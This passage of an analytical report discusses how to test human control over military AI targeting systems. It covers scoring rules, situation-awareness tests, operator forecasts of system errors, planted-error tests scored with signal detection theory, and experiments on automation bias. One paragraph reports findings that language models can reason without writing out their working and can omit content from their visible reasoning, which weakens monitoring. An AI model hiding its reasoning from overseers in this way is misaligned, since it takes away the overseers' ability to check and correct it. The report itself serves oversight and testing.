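The operator has a stop button that always works, but each action becomes irreversible as soon as the operator can see it. Pressing the button might prevent the next action, but nobody could have intervened in the one the operator has just seen. The system still loses only a tenth of the available points.

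Whether 0.90 is enough depends on the target. Nayak and colleagues calculate the pass mark as 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which they set at 15. The system passes if π is 0.85, because the pass mark is then 0.875, but it fails if the target is certainly civilian (π = 1), because the pass mark rises to 0.98.

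The formula converts an 85 percent chance that a target is civilian into a required score of 0.85 for understanding, prediction, time and audit. The law of war does not establish that conversion. Nayak and colleagues describe the result as a design choice and note that no court has adopted their value of R.

They also recognize that a good total can hide a serious weakness. In their example, a system scores 1 on everything except override, where it scores 0.60, and passes with a total of 0.88. They therefore say evaluators must also compare each item with its own minimum. With π at 0.85, the minimum is about 0.93 for override and 0.85 for everything else, so a system that leaves no time to intervene would fail.

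But their proposed treaty language omits the minimums. It would generally make a state responsible for harm caused by an autonomous cyber weapon unless the state showed that the weapon's total score exceeded the pass mark at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. A weapon that left no time to intervene could still exceed the pass mark.

Different weights would not fully solve the problem. If all five items had a weight of 0.20, a system with no time to intervene and full marks on the other items would score 0.80, below the pass mark of 0.875. But with a time score of 0.4, it would score 0.88 and pass. Any weighted average lets high scores offset low ones to some extent, and the total can never be lower than the lowest item.

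### Using the lowest item

An evaluator could instead use the lowest item score as the overall score. The table compares this rule with the weighted total and the separate minimums, with π at 0.85. It includes two cases from Nayak and colleagues: a hypothetical network-defense system and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US infrastructure that received the highest total of their eleven real cases.

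| System | Weighted total | Lowest item | Meets every minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect except for time to intervene | 0.90 | 0 | No |
| Perfect except for an override score of 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 | No |
| Hypothetical defensive system | 0.91 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Volt Typhoon | 0.66 | 0.61 | No |

The lowest-item rule needs no weights and exposes the missing time. But it gives a 0 both to a system that fails one item and to a system that fails all five, so a developer who fixed four of five problems would get no credit. It also treats every item as equally essential, even though a missing log makes a strike harder to investigate but doesn't prevent the operator from thinking carefully beforehand. Evaluators can avoid this second problem by setting a separate minimum for each item, with a high one for override and a lower one for audit, but they then have to justify five minimums.

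All three rules depend on the scores being right. Nayak and colleagues tested whether their item descriptions were clear enough by having three separate instances of a large language model score the same cases from one-line summaries. The instances agreed closely, though least closely on time to intervene. But they gave the hypothetical defensive system only 0.80 to 0.82, below the pass mark, whereas it had previously passed with 0.91. Close agreement among copies of one model is also weak evidence that the scores are valid, since the copies may make the same mistakes.

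When the software or its surroundings change, the scores for understanding and prediction may no longer be valid, even if those for override and audit still are, and an unchanged total would not show this difference.

### Opportunity without judgment

A checklist or weighted score based on an operator's screen, available time and power to refuse can show whether the operator had an opportunity to exercise judgment, but not whether they took it. An operator who checks every target and one who approves everything without looking get the same result if they work under the same conditions.

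An investigator can learn more from a missing condition than from one that was met. If operators had no time to act, their judgment at that moment cannot have affected the strike, whatever they were thinking. But someone may have exercised judgment earlier. The loitering munition would score 0 for override even if its commander had carefully studied the area before launch.

People can have the opportunity to exercise judgment and still judge badly. In 2015, US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after mistaking it for a Taliban target. Madison and colleagues attribute the mistake to inadequate intelligence and poor communication, and note that the forces failed to positively identify the target or correctly follow the rules of engagement. Those rules existed before the attack, so an inspector using Boutin and Woodcock's list could have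 marked the rules of engagement item as met the day before.

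## Testing whether operators understand the situation and can predict the system

An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a drone's video showed a bus near the target, but not that the operator noticed it. Testers can learn more by asking operators what they know. Operators need this knowledge to judge a strike well, although it is not the same as judgment. Factual questions also usually have right answers, even when questions about proportionality do not.

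### Freezing the simulation

Researchers who study how people work with machines call this knowledge situation awareness. The most widely used model, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means for the task, and projecting what will happen next. An operator of the imaginary recommendation system might perceive a truck and a school, comprehend that the blast would reach the school, and project that pupils will come out in ten minutes.

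Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests all three levels in a simulator:

1. Testers interview experienced operators to establish what information each decision requires, and write questions about it.
2. They run a simulated mission, stop it at moments the operator cannot anticipate, and blank the screens.
3. The operator answers questions such as "Where are the civilian vehicles?" and "Which vehicle will reach the bridge first?"
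4. The testers compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation and calculate the share of correct answers at each level.

In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, and suggest SAGAT as the best current practice. One of those reviews looked at 152 studies in which researchers had expected a difference in awareness, for instance between experts and novices. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5 percent of them, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used the technique as intended. In some of the remaining studies, the expected difference may not have existed.

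Those figures compare groups or conditions. To decide whether an individual operator is ready, a tester needs scores that are consistent for individuals, and there is less evidence that they are. In a study of nursing students, a standard index of internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, while researchers usually want at least 0.7.

Easier methods have larger flaws. Some testers leave the simulation running and time the operator's answers, but operators can postpone a question until they are less busy, so the test may miss the moments that matter most. This method detected expected differences in only 64 percent of studies. Operators can also rate their own awareness after a mission, but an operator who never saw the bus has no reason to give a low rating. Moens and colleagues report that these ratings mostly fail to match SAGAT scores, and may instead reflect how confident or busy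 the operators felt.

Military testers nevertheless rely mainly on surveys. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes the armed forces' practice as inconsistent and rarely objective, with no standard method. One reason is that testers cannot easily freeze a field exercise with real vehicles and aircraft. Green and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the Pentagon, suggest adding simulator sessions or a separate exercise of less than a day. They also propose scoring the reports that units already send about things their commander has asked them to look for, though nobody has yet validated this idea. If a test area contains 50 such things, testers can count how many the unit reported and how many of the reports were accurate.

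SAGAT can reveal some effects of automation. In an experiment that Green and colleagues describe, an operator understood the situation less well when monitoring a fully automated system than when the system was partly automated or not automated. But questions about the battlefield don't test whether the operator understands the software. Testers can add questions with known answers, such as which sensor has failed. If the model is opaque, however, they can't reliably mark an operator's explanation of why it labelled a truck as a rocket launcher, because they don't know the correct answer themselves.

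Operators who understand the situation are more likely to make good decisions, but they can still make bad ones. For example, an operator who can locate a school on a blank map may still approve a strike next to it.

### Comparing the time available with the time needed

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, says human control of weapons requires enough time to deliberate. He distinguishes fast, automatic reasoning from the slower reasoning people use for difficult decisions. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt and favours whatever a computer has suggested. Someone relying on it might see people loading muck rakes onto a truck and conclude that they were loading rifles. Sharkey therefore rejects weapons that attack unless a person vetoes the target within a short time, but he does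 not specify how much time would be enough.

Testers can estimate how many proposals an operator can fully check in an hour with a particular system. They would give skilled operators a sample of targets with the machine's recommendations hidden, and time how long the operators take to identify each target and look for civilians nearby. Suppose this takes 90 seconds. If the system sends 60 proposals an hour, even a conscientious operator can fully check at most 40 of them, and the other 20 will get a partial check or none.

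A second operator would raise the average to 120 seconds per proposal, which seems enough unless proposals arrive in bursts. If ten arrive in five minutes, two operators again have 60 seconds for each. Testers should therefore calculate the time budget for the busiest periods and for targets that are hard to identify. Investigators can do similar arithmetic with the seconds per target reported in real wars, if they know what each check involved.

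The time needed also depends on where testers measure it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions that set military work apart from civilian uses of robots, including delayed or intermittent signals, injuries, psychological stress and the loss of team members. An operator who needs 90 seconds in a quiet room may need much longer when the video keeps freezing. Research on people working with autonomous systems offers limited help because most of it comes from laboratories. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the 76 studies in an earlier review were laboratory studies.

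Operators can't check some targets, however much time they have. If the recommendation system identifies a launcher from a pattern in radar and radio signals that no person can interpret, and the video shows only a tarpaulin, an extra minute won't give the operator any independent evidence. The tester should record that no check was possible, rather than that the operator had too little time.

Workload ratings can help explain why operators fail to use the time they have. The most common scale, the NASA Task Load Index, asks people to rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort and frustration, and their own performance. A high rating suggests the operator had little attention to spare. A low rating is ambiguous, because the work may feel easy to an expert or to someone who has stopped checking.

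A long decision doesn't prove thought either, since an operator may spend three minutes talking to a colleague or looking for reasons to approve a target they have already accepted. Screen recordings can rule out some of these possibilities. Eye tracking can show whether the operator looked at the truck, but Moens and colleagues point out that it captures only perception, the lowest of the three levels. Short decisions can also mislead, because experts recognize familiar patterns quickly. However, Green and colleagues warn that experts' expectations can make them miss evidence that contradicts those patterns.

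### Asking operators to predict the system

Operators also need to know how an AI system behaves, especially where it tends to go wrong. Testers can measure this by showing operators new inputs, asking them to predict what the system will do, and comparing their predictions with what it does. Researchers call the property being tested simulatability. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used it in its explainable AI programme and defined it as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation.

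*ConSim* (2025) divides such a test into three phases. Testers first describe the task and the system, then show examples with the system's outputs, and finally show new examples with the outputs hidden. Only the last phase counts towards the score. For the recommendation system, an operator might see a drone image and radar data and say, "I'm 80 percent sure it will label this a rocket launcher." The tester then runs the same data through the software.

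Testing whether operators can predict the system requires a working copy of the software but no access to its internals. An opaque model is as easy to test this way as a readable one, and a company need not reveal how its model works. The tester scores each prediction against what the system did, and so doesn't need to know whether a truck really was a launcher or whether a reasonable commander would have thought a strike proportionate.

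*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this kind of forecast from predictions about altered inputs. For example, an operator who has seen the system label a truck as a launcher might have to predict how it would label the same truck covered in snow. This is a more demanding test of whether the operator knows which features matter.

Testers can also ask operators how likely the system's output is to be correct. The testers then need to know what the object was, but the question is closer to what operators do in service, when they see a recommendation and have to decide whether to believe it.

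#### Scoring the forecasts

Counting correct forecasts ignores how sure the operator was. The Brier score takes account of both. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the operator assigned to forecast i being right, and oᵢ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. They range from 0, for someone who is always certain and always right, to 1, for someone who is always certain and always wrong.

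Suppose an operator says 90 percent each time and is right in 7 cases out of 10. Each correct forecast adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. An operator who always says 50 percent gets the same score, because each forecast adds 0.25 whatever the outcome.

The table compares four operators who are all right in 7 cases out of 10.

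| Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.25 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 0.21 |
| 90% in the seven cases they got right, 50% in the three they got wrong | 0.08 |

The operator who says 70 percent has the right overall confidence but cannot tell easy cases from hard ones. The operator in the last row would be the most useful of the four in service, because that operator can tell them apart and would know which recommendations needed a closer look.

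#### Why the test needs unusual cases

A test made up mostly of familiar scenes can give an excellent score to someone who knows almost nothing about the system's weaknesses. Suppose the recommendation system is right in 95 percent of familiar scenes but only half of snowy ones. An operator who has never considered snow gives every output a 95 percent chance of being correct. The operator's expected score (lower is better) is about 0.05 in familiar scenes and 0.45 in snowy ones, where always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. But if the test has 95 familiar scenes and five snowy ones, the operator's expected average is only about 0.07.

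Testers should include enough unusual cases to score them separately. These might include smoke, decoys, damaged sensors, and civilian machinery that resembles a weapon. Testers should also compare each operator's predictions with those of a simple rule, such as always giving the system's average accuracy, since an operator who can't beat that rule has shown no knowledge of individual cases. And they should warn operators that failures will be more common in the test than in service. Otherwise, an operator with accurate expectations about normal service could look overconfident.

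Testers cannot cover every unusual case, especially with an opaque model, and an enemy will search for the ones they missed. A good score shows only that the operator can predict the tested version in conditions like those tested.

For systems that outperform people, asking operators to forecast when the output will be wrong is a better test than asking them to forecast the output itself. People who could predict everything a system would do would have little need for it, and the best reason to use the recommendation system may be that it finds launchers people would miss. Operators can still learn that the system is unreliable in snow or near farms, even if they can't predict every output.

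An operator who predicts the system's errors well may still not act on that knowledge, so testers also have to watch how operators respond to actual recommendations, including some with planted errors.

### Whether explanations help

The directive calls for technology that personnel can understand, and Senator Kelly's bill would require sufficient information about a system's "decision logic". Developers often try to meet such demands by adding explanations, such as a coloured overlay on the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Testing whether operators can predict what the system will do can show whether these explanations help.

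One method is to ask people to predict a system's behavior, show them explanations, and then ask them to predict again. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase test of this kind with both people and language models. Testers who use it with operators would need a comparison group that receives no explanations, because people may improve through practice alone.

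In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line also rose and fell, so participants needed a coloured overlay to find the stretch that mattered. The overlay did not reveal which class the AI had chosen.

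Each participant made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 scored predictions without it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. For one group, the overlay covered exactly the right stretch, and for the other three, the researchers shifted the overlay so that only part of it overlapped that stretch.

| Share of the overlay in the right place | Mean share of correct predictions | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
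|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Participants with the two least accurate overlays did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and none of them got more than 15 of the 20 predictions right. The difference between the top two groups was too uncertain to show whether a small inaccuracy matters. Even with perfect overlays, participants split into those who predicted well and those who stayed near chance.

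Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect overlays, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the least accurate overlays, 37 percent still agreed, though participants as a group could barely predict the AI in that condition. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy only when the overlays were perfect, and only weakly to moderately. A military that asks operators whether they understand a system could therefore certify many who do not.

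Some people predicted well but did not describe the rule correctly. Among the 23 people with perfect overlays who got at least 16 predictions right, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some of these last 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words. Others may have found a habit that worked on these graphs but would fail on different ones, which is another reason to test operators in unusual conditions.

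The experiment has limits as evidence about military operators. The participants were online volunteers who typically finished in about 12 minutes, whereas operators would train for much longer. But the task was easier in some ways than military work, since the AI followed one simple rule and never made a mistake. Every group received explanations, so the results cannot show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. Twenty predictions are also too few to certify an individual, because about 1 in 50 people who only guessed would still get 15 or more right.

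Because the simulated AI was always right, the study could not test whether explanations help people catch errors. Earlier results are mixed. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an experiment on stock prices in which explanations helped people estimate whether a model's outputs were correct. It also cites later work in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong outputs. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment in which misleading explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds with an AI's help, especially if they were not experts. In another, on architectural styles, incorrect explanations reduced people's accuracy both while they worked with the AI and when they later worked alone.

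These results suggest that explanations help when they expose a mistake the user can recognize. An alert operator may reject the target if an overlay shows that the recommendation system relied on the muddy track rather than the truck, but may feel reassured if the overlay covers the truck, even though the label is wrong. Baer and colleagues recommend varying the accuracy of the AI and of its explanations separately. Military testers could do the same to see whether operators notice bad reasoning when an accurate explanation reveals it, and whether a plausible explanation keeps them from noticing it.

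Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can predict a system's behavior without using the explanations. A model might predict well from prior knowledge of similar tasks, which would not show whether an operator could use the explanation. Developers could use language models to screen out poor designs, but they would still have to test the operators.

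### Written reasoning from language models

The reasoning that a language model writes out may be incomplete, even though it looks like a much better explanation than a coloured overlay. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

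An operator therefore can't assume that a targeting assistant's written reasons include what determined its answer. But testers can check a stated reason by experiment. If the assistant attributes the label "rocket launcher" to the launch rails, they can remove the rails from the image and run the assistant again. If the label stays the same, the stated reason was at best incomplete, since something else in the image was enough to produce the label. If the label changes, the rails mattered in that image, though testers would have to repeat the experiment on other images before telling operators to rely on such explanations.

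## Measuring when operators accept or reject the machine's advice

Even operators who can predict the machine's mistakes may over-rely on it, accepting its output when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting its output when it is right. Psychologists call the tendencies behind these errors automation bias and algorithm aversion. Tests for over- and under-reliance suit the recommendation system, whose operator has to answer every proposal, better than the loitering munition, whose commander receives none after launch.

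### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest statistic to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that an operator rejects. A commander might worry about an operator who never rejects a recommendation and feel reassured by one who rejects 5 percent, especially if the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time.

Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One operator approves all 1,000. Another rejects 50 at random and catches 2.5 errors on average. A third checks each target and rejects 50, of which 40 are errors.

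| Operator | Override rate | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct recommendations rejected, of 950 | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Rejects at random | 5% | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 90.5% |
| Checks each target | 5% | 40 | 10 | 98.0% |

Override and agreement rates can't distinguish the random operator from the careful one, because both agree with the machine 95 percent of the time. The share of right decisions is not much better, because an operator who never looks at a target can get 95 percent by going along with a machine that is right 95 percent of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on AI assistance, which often relies on accuracy and agreement rates. Neither shows whether a system's design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

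The override rate also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If an update halves the machine's errors, a careful operator should reject fewer recommendations, but the rate would also fall if the operator had stopped checking. Setting a minimum override rate would make the problem worse, since operators could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

### Scoring operators with planted errors

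To tell the random operator from the careful one, an evaluator has to know which recommendations were wrong. Nobody may ever find that out in combat, but an evaluator running a test can plant errors, which are recommendations known to be wrong. With 20 planted errors, the careful operator would catch an average of 16 and the random operator an average of one. The random operator would have less than a 2 percent chance of catching four or more.

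Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar, provides a way to score the results. It separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they give one answer or the other. Here the "signal" is a mistake by the machine, and the evaluator needs two rates:

- the hit rate (H), which is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects;
- the false-alarm rate (F), which is the share of correct recommendations that the operator rejects.

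A low hit rate indicates over-reliance, and a high false-alarm rate indicates under-reliance. Some researchers define the terms the other way round. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. The sensitivity score below is the same under either definition.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the difference between the two rates after conversion to standard normal scores:

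d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The careful operator has a hit rate of 40/50, or 0.80, and a false-alarm rate of 10/950, or about 0.0105. That gives a d′ of 0.84 − (−2.31), or about 3.15. The random operator rejects 5 percent of wrong recommendations and 5 percent of correct ones, so d′ is 0.

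Response bias is the operator's general leaning towards approving or rejecting. A common measure is:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

With the definitions used here, a positive value means the operator leans towards approval. The random operator scores about 1.64 and the careful one about 0.73. Leaning somewhat towards approval is reasonable when 95 percent of recommendations are correct.

The operator who approves everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, for which z has no finite value. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of recommendations in each group. In this example, the corrected rates are 0.5/51 and 0.5/951, which give a d′ of about 0.94 for someone who never looked at a target. This false result arises because the test has many more correct recommendations than wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, the corrected d′ would be 0. In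 either case, testers should publish the raw counts with the score so that readers can see whether it reflects skill or the correction.

The formula also assumes that the evidence for correct and wrong recommendations follows bell curves of equal width. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses an alternative, A′, that does not depend on bell curves.

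Sensitivity is closer to what evaluators want to know, but bias matters too, and the right amount depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a military considers it nine times as bad to strike a mislabelled farm truck as to leave a real launcher alone. An operator who wants to minimize expected harm should then reject any target with more than a 10 percent chance of being mislabelled. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent. Someone has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other before the threshold can be calculated.

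### How to build a planted error

The best source of planted errors is the software itself. Testers can run it on thousands of images whose contents they know, collect its mistakes, and show them to operators with the original confidence scores and explanations. Testers can more easily invent errors, such as by labeling a picture of a bus "rocket launcher". But they can't predict which mistakes an opaque model would make or what confidence scores it would give, so invented errors may be much easier for operators to catch than real ones. Invented errors are still useful for situations the software has not yet encountered, such as a new kind of decoy.

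When a test includes wrong advice from the machine, operators must have some way to detect the error. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, and Ramos authorized an attack that wounded two Rangers. A test in which every source supported the same wrong answer would measure luck more than attention. To screen for such cases, testers can first give each one to skilled operators without the machine's recommendation and with plenty of time. If most of them can't identify the object, the case does not belong in the main score.

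Testers need to choose the correct recommendations as carefully as the wrong ones. If every planted error comes with a blurry image and every correct recommendation with a sharp one, operators can score well by rejecting whatever is blurry. Testers should therefore include blurry images of launchers as well as of farm trucks.

Testers also need to allow for rejections unrelated to the machine's accuracy. Suppose the software correctly identifies a launcher parked beside a school, and the operator rejects the strike because too many children might die. A simple scoring rule would count that as a false alarm and lower the operator's score for exercising the judgment that the policy is meant to protect. Testers can avoid this by asking operators separately whether the label is correct and whether they would strike. They can use the answers to the first question to calculate d′. The second question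 often has no agreed answer, and an operator with an excellent d′ could still be bad at judging proportionality.

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A tester could test for errors of omission by switching off the software's usual warning about civilians as a bus approaches the target. An operator who waits for the warning will not react to the bus.

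Planted errors are safest in a simulator. Airport security services project images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, and a screener who misses one of these images harms no one. In a live military system, though, someone could fire at a planted target if the operator approved it. Testers would need a reliable way to keep that approval from reaching the weapon, and the test would still distract the operator from real targets.

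Test cases also become less useful as operators tell each other about them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using signal detection theory to score how well employees check an AI's work, and warns that a question no longer measures the same thing once it has circulated among candidates. A military would therefore need a large, secret supply of test cases.

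Planted errors work as well with opaque systems as with readable ones, because testers need to know only the object's true identity. But testers can plant only the kinds of mistake they have found or imagined, and the software may make other kinds after it is updated or its surroundings change.

### How often to insert them

There is no accepted standard for how often the machine's advice should be wrong in a test. If testers keep to the system's real error rate of 5 percent, they need 1,000 recommendations to include 50 errors, which takes almost 17 hours at 60 recommendations an hour. If they make half the recommendations wrong, they need only 100, which takes less than two hours, but operators will soon notice that the machine has become unreliable and check its advice more carefully than usual.

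Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how large this distortion could be. Suppose an operator's ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones is d′ = 2. In a test where half the recommendations are wrong, the operator might have no bias (c = 0) and would catch 84 percent of errors while rejecting 16 percent of correct recommendations. In service, where errors are rare, the same operator might require much stronger evidence before rejecting a recommendation (c = 1). The operator would then catch 50 percent of errors and reject about 2 percent of correct recommendations, even though d′ had not changed.

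Operators may become worse at telling good advice from bad if they stop checking it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people followed wrong advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators of a highly accurate targeting system may therefore be the least attentive, and a short test full of errors would not reveal this.

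A reasonable compromise is to run two kinds of test. A dense session can estimate d′ quickly and cover many types of error. A few errors scattered over weeks of ordinary simulator shifts can then show how much of that ability operators use when they expect the machine to be right. The second test will be less precise. An operator who catches 16 of 20 errors could have a long-run hit rate from about 56 to 94 percent, so testers may have to combine the results of a whole unit.

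Operators are likely to try harder when they know a test is under way. Testers can keep the timing secret, but they probably can't hide for long that some errors are planted. Knowing about the planted errors has a useful side effect, because operators who think any recommendation might be a test have a reason to check them all. But the results would then describe operators who are tested regularly, and might not apply if the testing stopped.

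Tests should also cover the end of long shifts. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment in which participants looked for undersea threats, sometimes with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection when participants were alert. When they were tired, their detection with the software did not get worse, but they became more confident about threats that were not there. Recording only the final decisions would have missed that change.

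Stakes are the hardest condition to reproduce. In a simulator, nobody dies and rejecting a target has no consequences. In a war, an operator who rejects a real launcher may fear that its rockets will kill other soldiers that night, and one who approves a mislabelled truck may kill a family. Testers cannot easily predict whether operators will approve strikes more or less readily without this pressure. They could recreate some of it by letting a rejected launcher fire later in the scenario, and by making operators explain their decisions to a superior who wants more strikes.

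### Experiments on following wrong advice

Most of the early evidence about decisions on the use of force came from civilians. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft as friendly or enemy and could change their answers after receiving advice. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after advice from an algorithm. Their predicted probability of doing so was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include both good and bad changes, so they measure the advice's influence more directly than they measure over-reliance.

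Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger effects. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, which participants had to remember. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

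| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they received no feedback during the task, so they could not learn that its advice was worthless. They could check it only against their memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds. The experiments show that people who are unsure will often defer to a machine even when they imagine that lives are at stake, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained operator with live video would defer. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

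In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, then completed ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

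Over-reliance meant changing an answer to match wrong advice from the algorithm. The study counted it only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets over-relied in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). But these totals include rounds in which the advice was right, so over-reliance was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

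That is encouraging for the Army, although it does not show that military training made the difference. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They also found the task much harder. In the practice rounds they averaged 52 percent, about chance, while the cadets averaged 77 percent. The model adjusts for practice scores, but it can't adjust for every difference between the groups.

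Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right in this experiment, though it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system. In service, a label such as "fully tested" could remain in use after a change in the software or its surroundings had made it inaccurate.

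Professional experience may not give complete protection either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
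|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group did far worse when the machine's suggestion was wrong. Reading a mammogram takes more skill than comparing wing shapes, which may be why the radiologists deferred so much more often than the cadets. The 30 percent error rate also gave the radiologists good reason to distrust the machine, and they might have caught fewer mistakes if it had been wrong only 5 percent of the time.

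### Experiments on rejecting good advice

Under-reliance can kill civilians too. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Rejecting a machine's correct target proposals mostly lets real targets survive, perhaps to attack later, but rejecting its correct warning that an object is civilian can kill many civilians. Testers should therefore plant correct warnings as well as wrong targets, and check whether operators heed the warnings.

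The largest recent experimental study of military personnel found more evidence of distrust of AI advice than of deference to it. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from the AI. The difference was especially clear when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this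 is a single study with clear limitations.

These results are evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI recommends. But people who trust an AI less than a human officer aren't necessarily under-relying on it, because the officer may deserve more trust. They may even be over-relying on it. For example, participants might approve 60 percent of the strikes that human officers proposed and 50 percent of those that the AI proposed, when only 40 percent of each deserved approval. They would then show algorithm aversion while still approving too many of the AI's strikes.

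Giving participants more detail removed their relative distrust of the AI, and the abstract describes their evaluations as more thoughtful. To find out whether the detail also made them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, testers would have to include both kinds and calculate d′ with and without the detail. If approvals of good and bad recommendations rose equally, the detail would have changed the participants' bias without improving their sensitivity.

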